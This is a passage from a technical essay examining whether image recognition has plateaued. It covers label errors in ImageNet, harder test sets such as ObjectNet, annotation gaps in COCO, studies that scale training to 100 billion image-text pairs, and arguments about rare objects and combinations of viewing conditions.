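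The corrections also disagree with each other. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) compared the earlier relabelling studies and found that they had corrected some images inconsistently. Guo found that the ReaL labels and those of Volkov and colleagues agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. Both sets reject the original label for about 6%. Even careful annotators make many mistakes. When the answer from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, differed from the new labels of Kisel and colleagues, the annotators rechecked the images and accepted or added its answer in about half of the cases.

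The true share of wrong labels could be anywhere from 6% to 20%. This uncertainty doesn't much affect the argument about a plateau, because even the lowest estimate is several times larger than the roughly one-point difference between the best encoders on ImageNet.

### Three newer tests

Researchers have built several tests to replace or supplement ImageNet. Three of them use ImageNet's categories but get their pictures in different ways.

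Benjamin Recht and colleagues created ImageNet-V2 (2019) to check whether networks had become too closely adapted to the one validation set that everyone used. They collected 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as possible, and the networks of the time scored 11 to 14 points lower on them than on the original set. But the new test also reproduced the faults of the old procedure. Vasudevan and colleagues sampled 100 apparent mistakes that their 3-billion-parameter network made on ImageNet-V2, and 47 were correct answers or had problematic labels, about the same share as on the original test.

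Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A from web photographs that ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, got wrong. Annotators then picked out 7,500 clear pictures of single objects from 200 categories. DenseNet-121, another standard network, got about 2% of them right, although such networks got around three quarters of the ordinary ImageNet images right.

Choosing images that a network got wrong risks selecting mislabeled ones, because a wrong label can make a correct answer count as an error. In ImageNet-Hard, a similar test, Guo found that 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no acceptable label. The human selection seems to have protected ImageNet-A from this problem. In a blind check of 200 of its images, one annotator found wrong labels on 10% of the images they could judge, about the same as in ImageNet. That figure is rough because 60 of the 200 were too unclear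 to judge.

ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so a later network that makes different mistakes will score higher on it even if it is no better overall. Rising scores on ImageNet-A therefore somewhat exaggerate progress.

ObjectNet doesn't have this problem. Andrei Barbu and colleagues (2019) asked people to photograph household objects in their own homes, and told them which way to turn each object, where to put it and what angle to photograph it from. The test includes chairs lying on their backs and kitchen tools on beds. No network was used to choose which images to keep. The labels are also more reliable because the photographers knew what the objects were, though viewers may not always recognise them. Networks that did well on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet.

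Volkov and colleagues estimated that at least about 4% of the labels in ImageNet-V2 are wrong, along with 6% in ImageNet-A and 2% in ObjectNet. They took images on which two very different AI models agreed, counted how often the shared answer contradicted the label, and subtracted the rate at which the same two models are jointly wrong on ImageNet. The method assumes that the two models behave the same way on all the tests, which is doubtful for ObjectNet's unusual views.

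### Equal on ImageNet, far apart on ObjectNet

Siméoni and colleagues tested DINOv3 and its competitors on all of these sets. For each encoder, they trained a linear probe on ImageNet and applied it to the other tests without further training. The table shows the accuracies of five encoders in percent. ViT-G and ViT-22B are Google networks with about 2 and 22 billion parameters.

| Encoder | Pretrained on | ImageNet | ReaL labels | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
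|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G | labels | 89.0 | 90.6 | 81.3 | 78.8 | 69.6 |
| ViT-22B | labels | 89.5 | 90.9 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 74.3 |
| Perception Encoder | web text | 89.3 | 90.4 | 81.6 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 87.3 | 89.9 | 79.5 | 81.7 | 66.4 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 88.4 | 90.4 | 81.4 | 86.9 | 79.0 |

Excluding DINOv2, the older version of DINOv3, the four encoders score within 1.1 points of each other on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, their scores span more than 10 points and the ranking changes. ViT-22B has the best ImageNet score of the four but is almost 6 points behind the Perception Encoder on ObjectNet.

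Some of that gap could come from the test procedure, for instance the size of the images. The figures for the two Google networks come from an earlier paper that used a slightly different procedure, and Siméoni and colleagues warn that they are not directly comparable with the rest.

Comparisons within one procedure avoid this difficulty and lead to the same conclusion. From ViT-G to ViT-22B, accuracy rises by half a point on ImageNet and 4.7 points on ObjectNet. From DINOv2 to DINOv3, it rises by 1.1 points on ImageNet and 12.6 points on ObjectNet. DINOv3 makes 9% fewer errors than DINOv2 on ImageNet and 37% fewer on ObjectNet, so the ImageNet score alone misses most of this improvement.

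Scores on ReaL and ImageNet-V2 vary almost as little across these encoders as scores on ImageNet, so correcting the labels or taking a new sample of the same kind is evidently not enough to separate them. The differences show up on ObjectNet, which has the unusual viewpoints and surroundings where Yuille and Liu had expected deep networks to fail. DINOv3 still gets a fifth of ObjectNet wrong, but errors of this kind have fallen the most.

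ObjectNet isn't a complete measure of ability either, because which encoder does better can depend on the test images. Web-DINO, another encoder trained on images alone, scores 69.7% on ObjectNet to DINOv2's 66.4%, but only 71.6% on ImageNet-A, where DINOv2 scores 81.7%.

### The same problem in detection

The standard test for detectors is COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 categories of object. Its score is average precision, averaged over ten thresholds for how much a predicted box must overlap the annotator's, from 50% to 95%, so a detector has to place its boxes almost exactly where the annotators did to score well. Siméoni and colleagues call performance on such tests "mostly saturated", so they also used COCO-O, which has the same categories but six unusual kinds of picture, including cartoons, paintings and scenes in bad weather.

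| Encoder and detector | COCO | COCO-O |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 with Co-DETR | 65.4 | 63.7 |
| Perception Encoder with DETA | 65.3 | 64.0 |
| DINOv3 with Plain-DETR | 65.6 | 66.4 |

DINOv3 leads by 0.2 to 0.3 points on COCO and by more than 2 points on COCO-O. The pattern resembles the one in classification, but the evidence is weaker because the comparison covers only three systems, each with a different detector on top of the encoder, and the gap is much smaller than on ObjectNet. COCO-O is also no longer clearly harder than COCO for such systems, since DINOv3 scores higher on COCO-O than on COCO.

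DINOv3's detector reaches 66.1 on COCO by combining results from several image sizes. Nobody seems to have published a clearly higher score by late 2026. Much of the recent effort has gone into speed instead. In a January 2026 comparison of real-time detectors in *YOLO26* (2026), the best one scored 59.9 with 127 million parameters, while DINOv3's encoder alone has 7 billion.

COCO's annotations also have faults. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people re-annotate the 5,000 validation images, and at least 11 people judged each object's category. The number of objects rose 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487, partly because the new annotations mark objects individually where the old ones sometimes marked a whole group. Missing boxes were by far the most common fault, followed by badly placed ones, and wrong categories were rare. When a detector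 finds an object the annotators missed, the benchmark normally counts the detection as a false positive.

Better annotations raised scores on ImageNet but lowered them on COCO. Grounding DINO, the strongest of the six detectors in the study, fell from 56.9 to 52.1, and RT-DETR fell from 52.4 to 47.2. Most of the added objects are small, partly hidden or tightly packed, and the detectors had missed many of them. The old annotations had therefore made the detectors look better than they were. None of the six comes near the 66 points of the record systems, so we don't know how those would do. But a test that includes the small objects leaves more room for improvement than the old COCO score suggests.

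Penquitt and colleagues saw an extreme form of what EVA-02 does on ImageNet when they tested detectors on KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car. Detectors trained on KITTI's own annotations had learned which objects its annotators leave out, and their scores fell from between 65 and 79 points to about 27 under new annotations, which also cover regions that the original test ignored. Grounding DINO, which had not specialised in KITTI's original annotations, rose from 29 to 39.

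### What a flat score can establish

If ImageNet accuracy no longer rises, more work of the kind already tried no longer helps on that test. That may be all that matters to someone who needs to recognize exactly those categories in that kind of photograph. The plateau is also a good reason to stop using the score to choose between the best networks.

To blame the method, critics need images that networks keep getting wrong even though the label is right and a person can see why. Vasudevan and colleagues tried to build such a test from their review. ImageNet-M consists of 68 images on which at least three of four strong networks made a major error. The panel checked every acceptable label, so a score of 100% should be possible. If scores stayed at 60% for years while networks and training sets kept growing, the critics would have a strong case. But the version of CoCa that scored 91.0% on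 ImageNet, which was not used to choose the images, already got 42 of the 68 right in 2022. With so few images, that score is uncertain by about 6 points either way, and the test favours newcomers for the same reason ImageNet-A does. A larger version of ImageNet-M would be more useful to the debate than another fraction of a point on ImageNet.

The second premise therefore fails for ImageNet classification, where much of the standstill comes from the test. The first premise may still be true. DINOv3 differs from DINOv2 in network size, training method and image selection, and any of these could have produced the 12.6-point gain on ObjectNet. The gain shows that deep networks were still improving while their ImageNet scores stood still, but it doesn't show whether more images alone would have helped.

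## What happened when training sets grew to billions of images

To test the first premise, that more data now brings only small gains, researchers have to vary the amount of data and keep the rest of the training setup fixed. Few groups can afford to do that with billions of images. Google DeepMind and Meta published such experiments in early 2025, and several teams added results in 2026.

### From 1 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs

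Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, collected 100 billion images from the web, each with its alternative text and page title. The largest sets reported until then held about 10 billion image-text pairs. The group removed harmful images, personal information and copies of test images from more than 90 common benchmarks, but did not filter for quality or language. They drew random samples of 1% and 10% as smaller sets, so all three contain the same mix of material.

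The group trained three sizes of SigLIP, Google's variant of CLIP, on each set, the largest with about 600 million parameters. Each network processed 100 billion images in total, counting repeats, so a network trained on the smallest set processed each image about a hundred times, and one trained on the largest set processed each image once. This design measures how much new images add compared with more repeats of the old ones, for the same amount of computing. It does not measure the benefit of longer training, which helped on all kinds of task even when the images were repeats.

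The table shows the errors of the largest network in percent.

| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| ImageNet, ten examples per category | 32.4 | 29.8 | 29.3 |
| Pet breeds, zero-shot | 10.3 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Bird species, ten examples per category | 41.6 | 39.1 | 36.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny images), zero-shot | 23.5 | 19.8 | 21.4 |
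| Average of 15 standard tests | 27.3 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

The first tenfold increase clearly helped. After the second, nine of the 15 tests improved and six got worse, and the average barely changed. A significance test across the standard benchmarks gave p = 0.9, so differences like these would be common even if the extra 90 billion images had no effect.

That test pools all the benchmarks, so it can miss a small gain on any one of them. ImageNet error did fall at every network size, both zero-shot and with ten examples per category. Zero-shot error fell by 0.3 points for the smallest network, 1.2 for the middle one and 0.7 for the largest. The random choice of the 50,000 test images could explain a difference of about half a point, so the two larger drops are probably real. On ImageNet alone, the result looks more like strongly diminishing returns than a plateau.

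Three training set sizes are too few to show where the error levels off. The three-point formula from the worked example gives a limit of 24.8% for the largest network, whose error is already 24.9%. For the middle network, the same formula gives a limit of 23.9%, more than four points below its current error of 28.5%. The smaller network is unlikely to have the lower limit, so ordinary variation between training runs is probably enough to distort the estimates.

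### Guessing the country and naming the object

Wang and colleagues also tested their networks on photographs from many parts of the world, where the extra data seemed to matter much more. One test used Dollar Street, a collection of pictures of household items from homes in different countries and income groups. With ten labelled examples per class, the largest network's error fell from 64.6% to 59.1% when the training set grew from 1 billion to 10 billion images, and to 53.7% at 100 billion, so the second tenfold increase helped about as much as the first. Across all the tests of cultural diversity, the improvement from 10 billion to 100 billion images was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

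But the classes in this Dollar Street test are places, so the classifier has to guess where someone took the photograph rather than name the object in it. A floor tile or a wall socket may be a better clue to the place than the object itself. The group tested naming separately, with zero-shot classification. It also used GeoDE, a set of everyday objects from six world regions, and Google's collection of landmarks. The table gives the largest network's errors in percent.

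| Task | Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the place | Dollar Street | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| Guess the place | GeoDE, country | 56.9 | 50.2 | 47.6 |
| Guess the place | GeoDE, region | 54.6 | 47.6 | 44.7 |
| Name the subject | Dollar Street | 50.0 | 48.6 | 47.4 |
| Name the subject | GeoDE | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Name the subject | Landmarks | 48.1 | 40.1 | 38.8 |

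Going from 10 billion to 100 billion images reduced the error by 3.7 points on average when the network had to guess the place, but by only 0.9 points when it had to name the subject, about the same as the gain on ImageNet. The mid-sized network's error in naming Dollar Street objects rose from 48.1% to 49.0%. Landmark recognition improved at all three network sizes, by 0.7 to 1.6 points. This makes sense because a network can hardly name a monument it has never seen, and a larger set includes more monuments.

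The results by income are even less encouraging, because a tenfold larger sample of the web barely improved recognition in the poorest homes, where it was worst. In the poorest of four income groups, the largest network named 33.9% of the objects correctly after training on 10 billion different images and 34.1% after training on 100 billion. In the richest group, it named about two thirds correctly in both cases. The two middle groups improved by 1.9 and 3.6 points. Some of the remaining error could come from the test, because its makers had to match 96 Dollar Street topics to ImageNet categories and the match may be loose.

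On a benchmark that matches images with captions in 36 languages, Wang and colleagues found only a weak relation between a network's score and its later gain from extra data. The Dollar Street naming test fits their finding, because nearly half the answers are wrong and the gain is still small. These results suggest that extra data doesn't always help where the error is high, so standard tests may have stalled for reasons other than being nearly solved.

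The benefit of more data is clearer for captions in rare languages. For seven languages with little text on the web, the largest network's average error fell from 73.7% to 70.9% when the training set grew from 10 to 100 billion image-caption pairs. For the more common languages, it fell from 43.1% to 41.8%. In Telugu, which makes up less than 0.04% of the data, the error in finding the right image for a caption fell by almost five points.

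### Fitted limits for one test of each kind

The group saved versions of each network after it had seen 3 to 100 billion images. For each training set, they fitted the usual scaling law to the errors as a function of the number of images seen. The fitted limit is therefore the error that would remain if training continued forever on the same images.

| Largest network | Exponent, 10 billion | Exponent, 100 billion | Limit, 10 billion | Limit, 100 billion |
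|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 0.64 | 0.52 | 24.5% | 23.3% |
| Dollar Street, guess the place | 0.56 | 0.64 | 56.4% | 52.5% |

With the full set, the network's error was within 1.6 points of its fitted limit on ImageNet and 1.2 points on Dollar Street, so more training on the same images would gain little. New images lower the limit, by 1.2 points on ImageNet and 3.9 on Dollar Street. Across the standard tests, the difference in limits was not significant (p = 0.09), although the evidence for a difference was stronger than in the measured errors.

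These limits are as uncertain as any from such a fit, but they show that "irreducible" error also depends on the training set.

### What the 100-billion-image study leaves open

An ImageNet error of 24.9% is far higher than wrong labels can explain, so this plateau has a different cause from the one among the best encoders. Other deep networks do better on the same test. For example, the MaMMUT network that Nezhurina and colleagues trained on only 1.4 billion pairs had an error of 19.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute their lower scores to using multilingual data, barely filtering it, and hiding half of each image from the network during training to save computing power.

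Language alone seems to make a large difference. In a side experiment, the group trained the middle network on 5 billion unfiltered English pairs. Its zero-shot ImageNet error was 24.3% after 30 billion images, compared with 28.5% for the same network after 100 billion images from the full multilingual set. The test's English class names do not explain the whole difference, because the English-trained network still had the lower error (30.7% against 33.7%) when the group used ten labelled photographs per category instead of names. It was much worse at guessing where Dollar Street photographs came from, with an error of 72.5% against 58.3%. It seems that, for any one test, the kind of data can matter more than a tenfold difference in quantity.

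Network size is harder to rule out. The group argues that its networks were large enough, because too little capacity would have hurt rare cultural concepts most, and results on those improved. This argument has some merit, but it rests largely on the place-guessing tests. With the full set, going from the middle to the largest network reduced ImageNet error by 3.6 points, five times the reduction that the largest network got from the last 90 billion images. More data also improved results on rare languages by a wider margin as the networks grew. The group did not train an encoder with several billion parameters, which might make better use of 100 billion images.

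All the images were 224 by 224 pixels, which blurs small objects, and the group did not build a filtered set at the 100-billion scale. Also, none of the 15 standard tests has the unusual viewpoints and settings of ObjectNet, so if new images help mainly with such photographs, the study could not have detected the improvement.

### The same images with and without text

SigLIP and CLIP learn from text, which could explain a flat curve. Two months after the Google study, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared the training methods directly in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained CLIP on 2 billion image-text pairs from the web and image-only encoders on the same images without the text. Earlier comparisons had usually trained CLIP on billions of web images and the image-only methods on a much smaller, cleaner set.

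The main measure was visual question answering. The researchers left each encoder unchanged, connected it to the same language model (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters) and trained the language model to answer questions about images. They averaged scores from 16 benchmarks in four groups: general questions, questions that need knowledge, questions about text and charts, and "vision-centric" questions, which depend on details such as the position and distance of objects. The benchmarks test much more than recognition, and the language model contributes to every answer.

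| Training | 1 billion parameters | 2 billion | 3 billion | 5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images and text | 52.3 | 53.0 | 53.2 | 52.5 | 53.0 |
| Web-DINO, images alone | 49.0 | 50.8 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 53.9 |
| Web-MAE, images alone | 49.2 | 50.6 | 50.9 | 51.5 | – |
| Web-DINO method, ImageNet only | 46.4 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 46.3 | – |

CLIP stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters. Web-DINO, which uses the DINOv2 method, kept improving up to 7 billion and overtook CLIP at 5 billion. Web-MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, also improved with size, so the benefit is not limited to one image-only method. The last row shows how a small training set hides the benefit of a larger network. With ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, a fivefold increase in parameters brought no improvement, although those networks were also trained on fewer images in total,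 about 0.4 billion instead of 2 billion, counting repeats.

The flat line for CLIP shows that the benefit of making the network larger levelled off under a fixed, short training, not that learning from text had reached its limit at 53 points. Each of these networks saw 2 billion images, which is few by the standards of text-trained encoders. In the same question-answering test at the same image size, a published CLIP-type encoder that had seen 12.8 billion images scored 54.8. SigLIP 2, with roughly 400 million parameters and 45 billion images seen, scored 56.3, more than three points above the 7-billion-parameter CLIP, although its training data were different. Fan and colleagues did vary the training length for the 7-billion-parameter networks, and Web-DINO stayed ahead of CLIP on average when both had seen the same number of images.

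Changing the objective while keeping the text can also help, as caption writing does in MaMMUT. Nezhurina and colleagues used their scaling laws to predict how CLIP and MaMMUT would do with more training. For CLIP with a large encoder and 12.8 billion images seen, they predicted a zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of 79.6%, and an earlier network of that kind had reached 79.2%. For MaMMUT with the same number of images seen, they predicted 82.0% (interval 81.5 to 82.6%), but their own network reached only 80.3%.

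Repetition may explain the shortfall, since the MaMMUT network saw each of its 1.4 billion images about nine times, while the curves were fitted to runs with little or no repetition. That would agree with the Google study, in which replacing repeated images with new ones helped noticeably between 1 and 10 billion images. But the measured advantage of MaMMUT over CLIP at this scale is about one point, half of what the curves predicted.

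### Which abilities levelled off

Fan and colleagues also trained the largest Web-DINO network for longer, increasing the number of images seen from 1 billion to 8 billion. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet and the average score in each group of questions, calculated from their results on individual benchmarks.

| Ability | 1 billion seen | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
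|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 73.4 | 74.4 | 74.7 | 74.5 |
| Knowledge | 46.5 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 48.0 |
| Vision-centric | 57.5 | 61.5 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| Text and charts | 26.7 | 31.4 | 35.6 | 39.4 |
| ImageNet linear probe | – | 86.0 | 86.3 | 86.5 |

Scores on knowledge questions levelled off after 2 billion images, and scores on general questions after 4 billion. Vision-centric scores peaked at 2 billion and then fell by more than two points. Only text and chart scores kept improving, by about four points each time the training set doubled. The overall average rose steadily, but after 2 billion images the entire rise came from text and charts.

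The training set has 2 billion pictures, so any training beyond that point repeats pictures the model has already seen. The flat rows show that second, third and fourth passes did not help with those questions, but leave open what 6 billion new pictures would have done.

Gains on the classic tests were modest. Enlarging Web-DINO from 1 to 7 billion parameters raised its ImageNet probe score from 84.7% to 86.0%, and quadrupling the images seen added another half a point. Wrong labels make differences at this level hard to interpret. Two other skills declined with longer training. In a linear test of segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a category, the score fell from 49.1 to 42.1 between 2 and 8 billion images seen, and the error in estimating distances rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Longer training apparently shifted the features towards reading text and away from precise layout. In a case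 like this, whether a researcher sees growth, a plateau or a decline depends on which skill they test.

### Larger recognition encoders in 2026

In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a Meta encoder with about 2 billion parameters. Its training images come mainly from a curated collection of about 15 billion image-text pairs from Facebook and Instagram. In one experiment, they fixed the training length at 500,000 steps and increased the number of unique images from 1 billion to 5 billion, repeating the smaller sets as necessary. Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy rose throughout. The experiment had the same design as Google's but used different data and a network more than three times as large. Its results agree with Google's finding that adding unique images still helps in the low billions, but it did not test the range in which Google's curve flattened.

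The finished encoder scores 89.3% on ImageNet with a linear probe, the same as Meta's earlier Perception Encoder. On ObjectNet it scores 83.8% to the Perception Encoder's 80.2%, which is 18% fewer errors, and it does so at a lower image resolution. The two are level on ImageNet-A.

The ObjectNet record was still improving in 2026. It is unclear how much the extra images contributed, because Xray also differs in its architecture, its three training stages and the source of its pictures. Snapshots that people post online may resemble ObjectNet's household scenes more than ordinary web images do. Similarity between training and test data clearly helps elsewhere. Xray learned from the platforms of Instagram's parent company, and when tested on connecting Instagram videos with similar advertisements, a smaller Xray encoder scored 67.0, while a Perception Encoder of the same size scored 56.1 (guessing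 gives 50).

*TuringViT* (2026) adds a controlled experiment with smaller sets, in which the same encoder was trained on 20 million, 100 million and 850 million curated pairs and tested zero-shot on ImageNet and five harder variants. Scores rose on all six tests without clearly saturating, and they rose most on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Each network made ten passes through its set, so the network with the largest set also received more than forty times as much training as the one with the smallest. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of new images from that of longer training, and its largest set is smaller than the 1 billion images at which the Google study begins. But it supports the suspicion that a study without ObjectNet will underestimate the benefit of more data.

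### Encoders inside multimodal models

Many encoders now process images for multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words. Wang and colleagues tested their middle-sized encoders in one such model, Google's PaliGemma. In the better of two set-ups, the average score was 75.1 after pretraining on 1 billion different images, 73.7 after 10 billion and 75.3 after 100 billion. The group attributed the dip at 10 billion to noise and saw no consistent gain on these tasks from a hundredfold increase in variety, at least with an encoder of this size and 50 million further training examples for the combined model.

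Encoders trained by generating text show a gentler slowdown. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) reports that scores for GenLIP, an encoder that learns by generating descriptions of images, rose steeply between 1 and 4 billion training samples. They rose more slowly from 4 to 8 billion, with only minor gains in question answering and captioning. Part of this slowdown would appear even if scores rose by the same amount with each doubling of the data, since going from 1 to 4 billion takes two doublings and going from 4 to 8 billion takes one. The developers nevertheless stopped at 8 billion because of this trend.

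*VIVAS* (2026) describes a multimodal model trained to predict visual content as well as text. Its average score over 27 benchmarks kept rising during pretraining on 2.4 trillion tokens (the small units into which such a model divides text and images), and its developers saw no sign of saturation. They fitted exponents of 0.102 and 0.079 for error against computing power in two successive stages, so ten times as much computing power removes only about a fifth of the error in the first stage and a sixth in the second. The reported formula has no term for irreducible error, so it cannot show a limit even if there is one. The benchmarks also test many skills, and Web-DINO showed how a rising average can come from just one of them.

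Some newer models have no separately trained image encoder. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) studies a design in which a single layer passes image patches directly into the model that also processes text. If this approach becomes standard, researchers will no longer be able to consider how much image data a model can use separately from text, because one network has to divide its capacity between the two.

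In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained multimodal models from scratch to find the best way to divide a computing budget between a larger network and more data. The best amount of visual data grew as the budget raised to the power 0.63, and the best amount of text as the budget raised to the power 0.53. With ten times the budget, a model should therefore get about 4.3 times as much visual data and 3.4 times as much text. By their formula, the best ratio of visual data to text would be 51 times higher for a model with a trillion parameters than for one with a billion.

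We can infer little about recognition from this result, although it looks like evidence that vision is far from saturated. The researchers used a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder without training it further, and they measured visual performance by how well the model generated images. A model may need far more images to learn to draw a bicycle than to recognise one.

### Where a plateau has been observed

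The step from 10 to 100 billion images in the Google study comes closest to a data plateau. It meets most of the conditions for one, since the number of unique images rose tenfold, the new images were of the same kind, and better test results were possible. The finding is based on the average of 15 standard tests, for encoders of up to about 600 million parameters that learn to match unfiltered, multilingual web images with text. Results on ImageNet and landmarks still improved slightly. The main weakness of the evidence is that the networks may have been too small to use the extra images.

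In Meta's experiments, CLIP encoders that had seen 2 billion images stopped improving at question answering once they exceeded 3 billion parameters, which is a plateau in network size, not in data. In image-only training, the abilities that levelled off did so while the network was repeating the same 2 billion images. Fan and colleagues did not test larger sets, so their experiments cannot show whether image-only encoders would also stall between 10 and 100 billion images.

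For standard recognition tests, the first premise is therefore largely right once a training set has about 10 billion images. Going by the Google study, adding 90 billion more would raise a zero-shot ImageNet score by only 0.3 to 1.2 points. The premise is much less secure for photographs like those in ObjectNet. Testing it there would require two encoders with several billion parameters each, one trained on 10 billion images and the other on 100 billion, with everything else the same.

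## Rare objects and rare combinations

The critics' third premise is that repairing some important failures would require an impractical amount of additional data. In its strongest form, the premise is that the world holds more cases than any data set can cover. These cases include rare objects, such as a wormsnake, and common objects in unusual positions or surroundings, such as a sofa seen from near the ceiling.

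### The long tail

In any large collection of photographs, a few kinds of object appear very often and many appear rarely. The rare kinds form the long tail, and a model can fail on them completely while still scoring high overall. Liu and Burghardt (2026), in *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, used 3.7 million pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in North America, more than half of which belong to a single class. Their best network classified 99.40% of the test images correctly, but its predictions for rare classes broke down when conditions differed strongly from those in training. In a collection of 3.7 million pictures, a 0.6% error rate would mean about 22,000 mistakes, which could include every picture of many rare species.

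### Accuracy and the number of examples

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) carried out the most thorough study of how rarity affects recognition, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They tested 10 CLIP networks and 24 models that generate images from text. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly class names and nouns in captions, from 27 tests and counted how often each appears in five public training sets of 3 million to 400 million captioned images.

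A program counted concepts in the captions by reducing words to their dictionary form and looking them up in an index. A tagging network called RAM++ identified which of the concepts appeared in each image. An image and its caption counted as an example of a concept only if both contained it. Requiring both was necessary because the image and caption had no concept in common in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the training set.

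For every CLIP network, average zero-shot accuracy on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of examples, *n*:

accuracy = p + q · log₁₀ n

Here *p* is the accuracy with a single example and *q* is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. A network therefore needs exponentially more examples to gain accuracy in equal steps. The same pattern appeared in how well the networks matched photographs with captions and in quality scores for generated images. The line describes averages over groups of concepts with similar counts, so individual concepts can lie well above or below it.

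Udandarao and colleagues ran two controls. The training set is more likely to contain near-copies of the test pictures for common concepts, which could explain the result. They therefore removed the 50 million images most similar to the test pictures from a set of 200 million and tested a network trained on the rest. It was much less accurate, but the straight line remained. The line also appeared with 30 million computer-generated images and captions, which had a deliberately different mix of concepts.

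Neither control rules out that rare things are harder to recognise for other reasons, since many are species with close lookalikes. A small experiment by Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, suggests that such inherent difficulty is not the main cause. They asked LLaVA, an open multimodal model, yes-or-no questions about bird species. Its accuracy was nearly 90% for some species and about 30% for others. After further training on a set in which the species were equally common, it did well on all of them. The birds had hardly appeared in LLaVA's original image training, so Yu and colleagues attributed the initial differences mainly to what its language model had learned from text.

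Another training set collected from the web would probably have much the same gaps. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the training sets, and concept counts were strongly correlated across the sets (0.63 to 0.97), even though their makers had collected and filtered the images differently.

Udandarao and colleagues then built Let It Wag!, a test covering 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, wormsnake and tropical kingbird. It has 130,000 web images with hand-checked labels. Forty CLIP networks scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. But among the larger networks, each additional point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.58 additional points on Let It Wag!, so the gap was smaller for networks that scored higher on ImageNet.

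### An object seen 100 times

Suppose a training set of 400 million images contains 100 examples of an ocarina, and the network recognises 30% of ocarinas. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in examples raises that rate by 10 percentage points. These accuracy figures are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way with other figures. If the training set grows by random sampling, ocarinas stay at one image in 4 million.

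| Examples of the object | Accuracy | Random web images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 400 million |
| 1,000 | 40% | 4 billion |
| 10,000 | 50% | 40 billion |
| 100,000 | 60% | 400 billion |
| 10 million | 80% | 40 trillion |

Reaching 60% would take four times as many images as the largest set in the Google study, and reaching 80% would take 400 times as many. A common object with 100,000 examples would start at 60% and also gain 10 points per step, so adding images at random would not narrow the 30-point gap between the rare object and the common one until the common one neared its maximum.

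The first step in the table takes 3.6 billion additional images if they are collected at random, but only 900 if someone deliberately collects pictures of ocarinas. The rule is therefore a strong argument against relying on random growth to cover rare objects, but a much weaker one against solving the problem with more data. Targeted collection is also limited, because someone has to know which objects are missing, and there are very many of them.

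The rule may not even predict what happens when a dataset grows at random. In the Google study, going from 10 to 100 billion images gave the largest network about ten times as many different pictures of everything, yet its error in naming the subject fell by only 0.9 points on average. Both versions trained on 100 billion images in total, counting repeats, so any given object appeared in training about equally often. The straight line may therefore depend more on how often a concept appears in training than on how many different pictures of it exist. The two rise together within a single training set, so the concept-frequency study can't separate them.

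### The argument from combinations

Even an object with millions of examples can appear in circumstances that no training image shows. Yuille and Liu put a number on this. They considered a graphics program that draws one object and has 13 settings, among them camera position, lighting and surface texture. With 1,000 possible values for each setting, the number of different images is

1,000¹³ = (10³)¹³ = 10³⁹

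The largest training set in the Google study has 10¹¹ images, so it could contain at most one in 10²⁸ of these. Many of the 10³⁹ images would look almost identical, but even ten values per setting would give 10¹³ images, a hundred times as many as the training set contains. That count covers only one object against a limited range of backgrounds. A second object adds its own settings, and each object can hide part of the other in many ways.

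Test sets have the same problem. The usual method assumes that a random sample of images represents the ones a system will meet later. If the possible images vastly outnumber the sample, a dangerous combination will probably be missing from it, and a high score won't show how the system handles that combination. Yuille and Liu's example is a baby sitting in the road, which data sets for self-driving cars almost never include. In their sofa experiment, the detector's average precision was between 0.59 and 1.00 with the camera 30 degrees above the sofa, depending on the side it was viewed from. At 60 degrees it was between 0.10 and 0.65. A test with few steep views would have missed most of this drop.

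They did not apply the argument to every task. They expected deep networks to do very well on medical scans, where an organ's surroundings vary little. The pancreas, for example, is always close to the duodenum.

The multiplication shows that neither machines nor people can learn by storing every combination. Yuille and Liu estimate that a person sees about 10⁹ images a year, or 3 × 10¹⁰ in thirty years, which is fewer than the Google network processed in training. Yet people can recognise a sofa from a new angle. The argument therefore depends on whether a learner needs examples of every combination or only of every value of each setting. Thirteen settings with 1,000 values each have 10³⁹ combinations but only 13,000 separate values. A network that has learned how dim light affects objects in general would not need examples of each object in dim light.

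Yuille and Liu considered it an open question whether deep networks can learn features that separate the factors in this way. They proposed compositional models because they doubted that the networks of 2018 could.

### Separating an object from its circumstances

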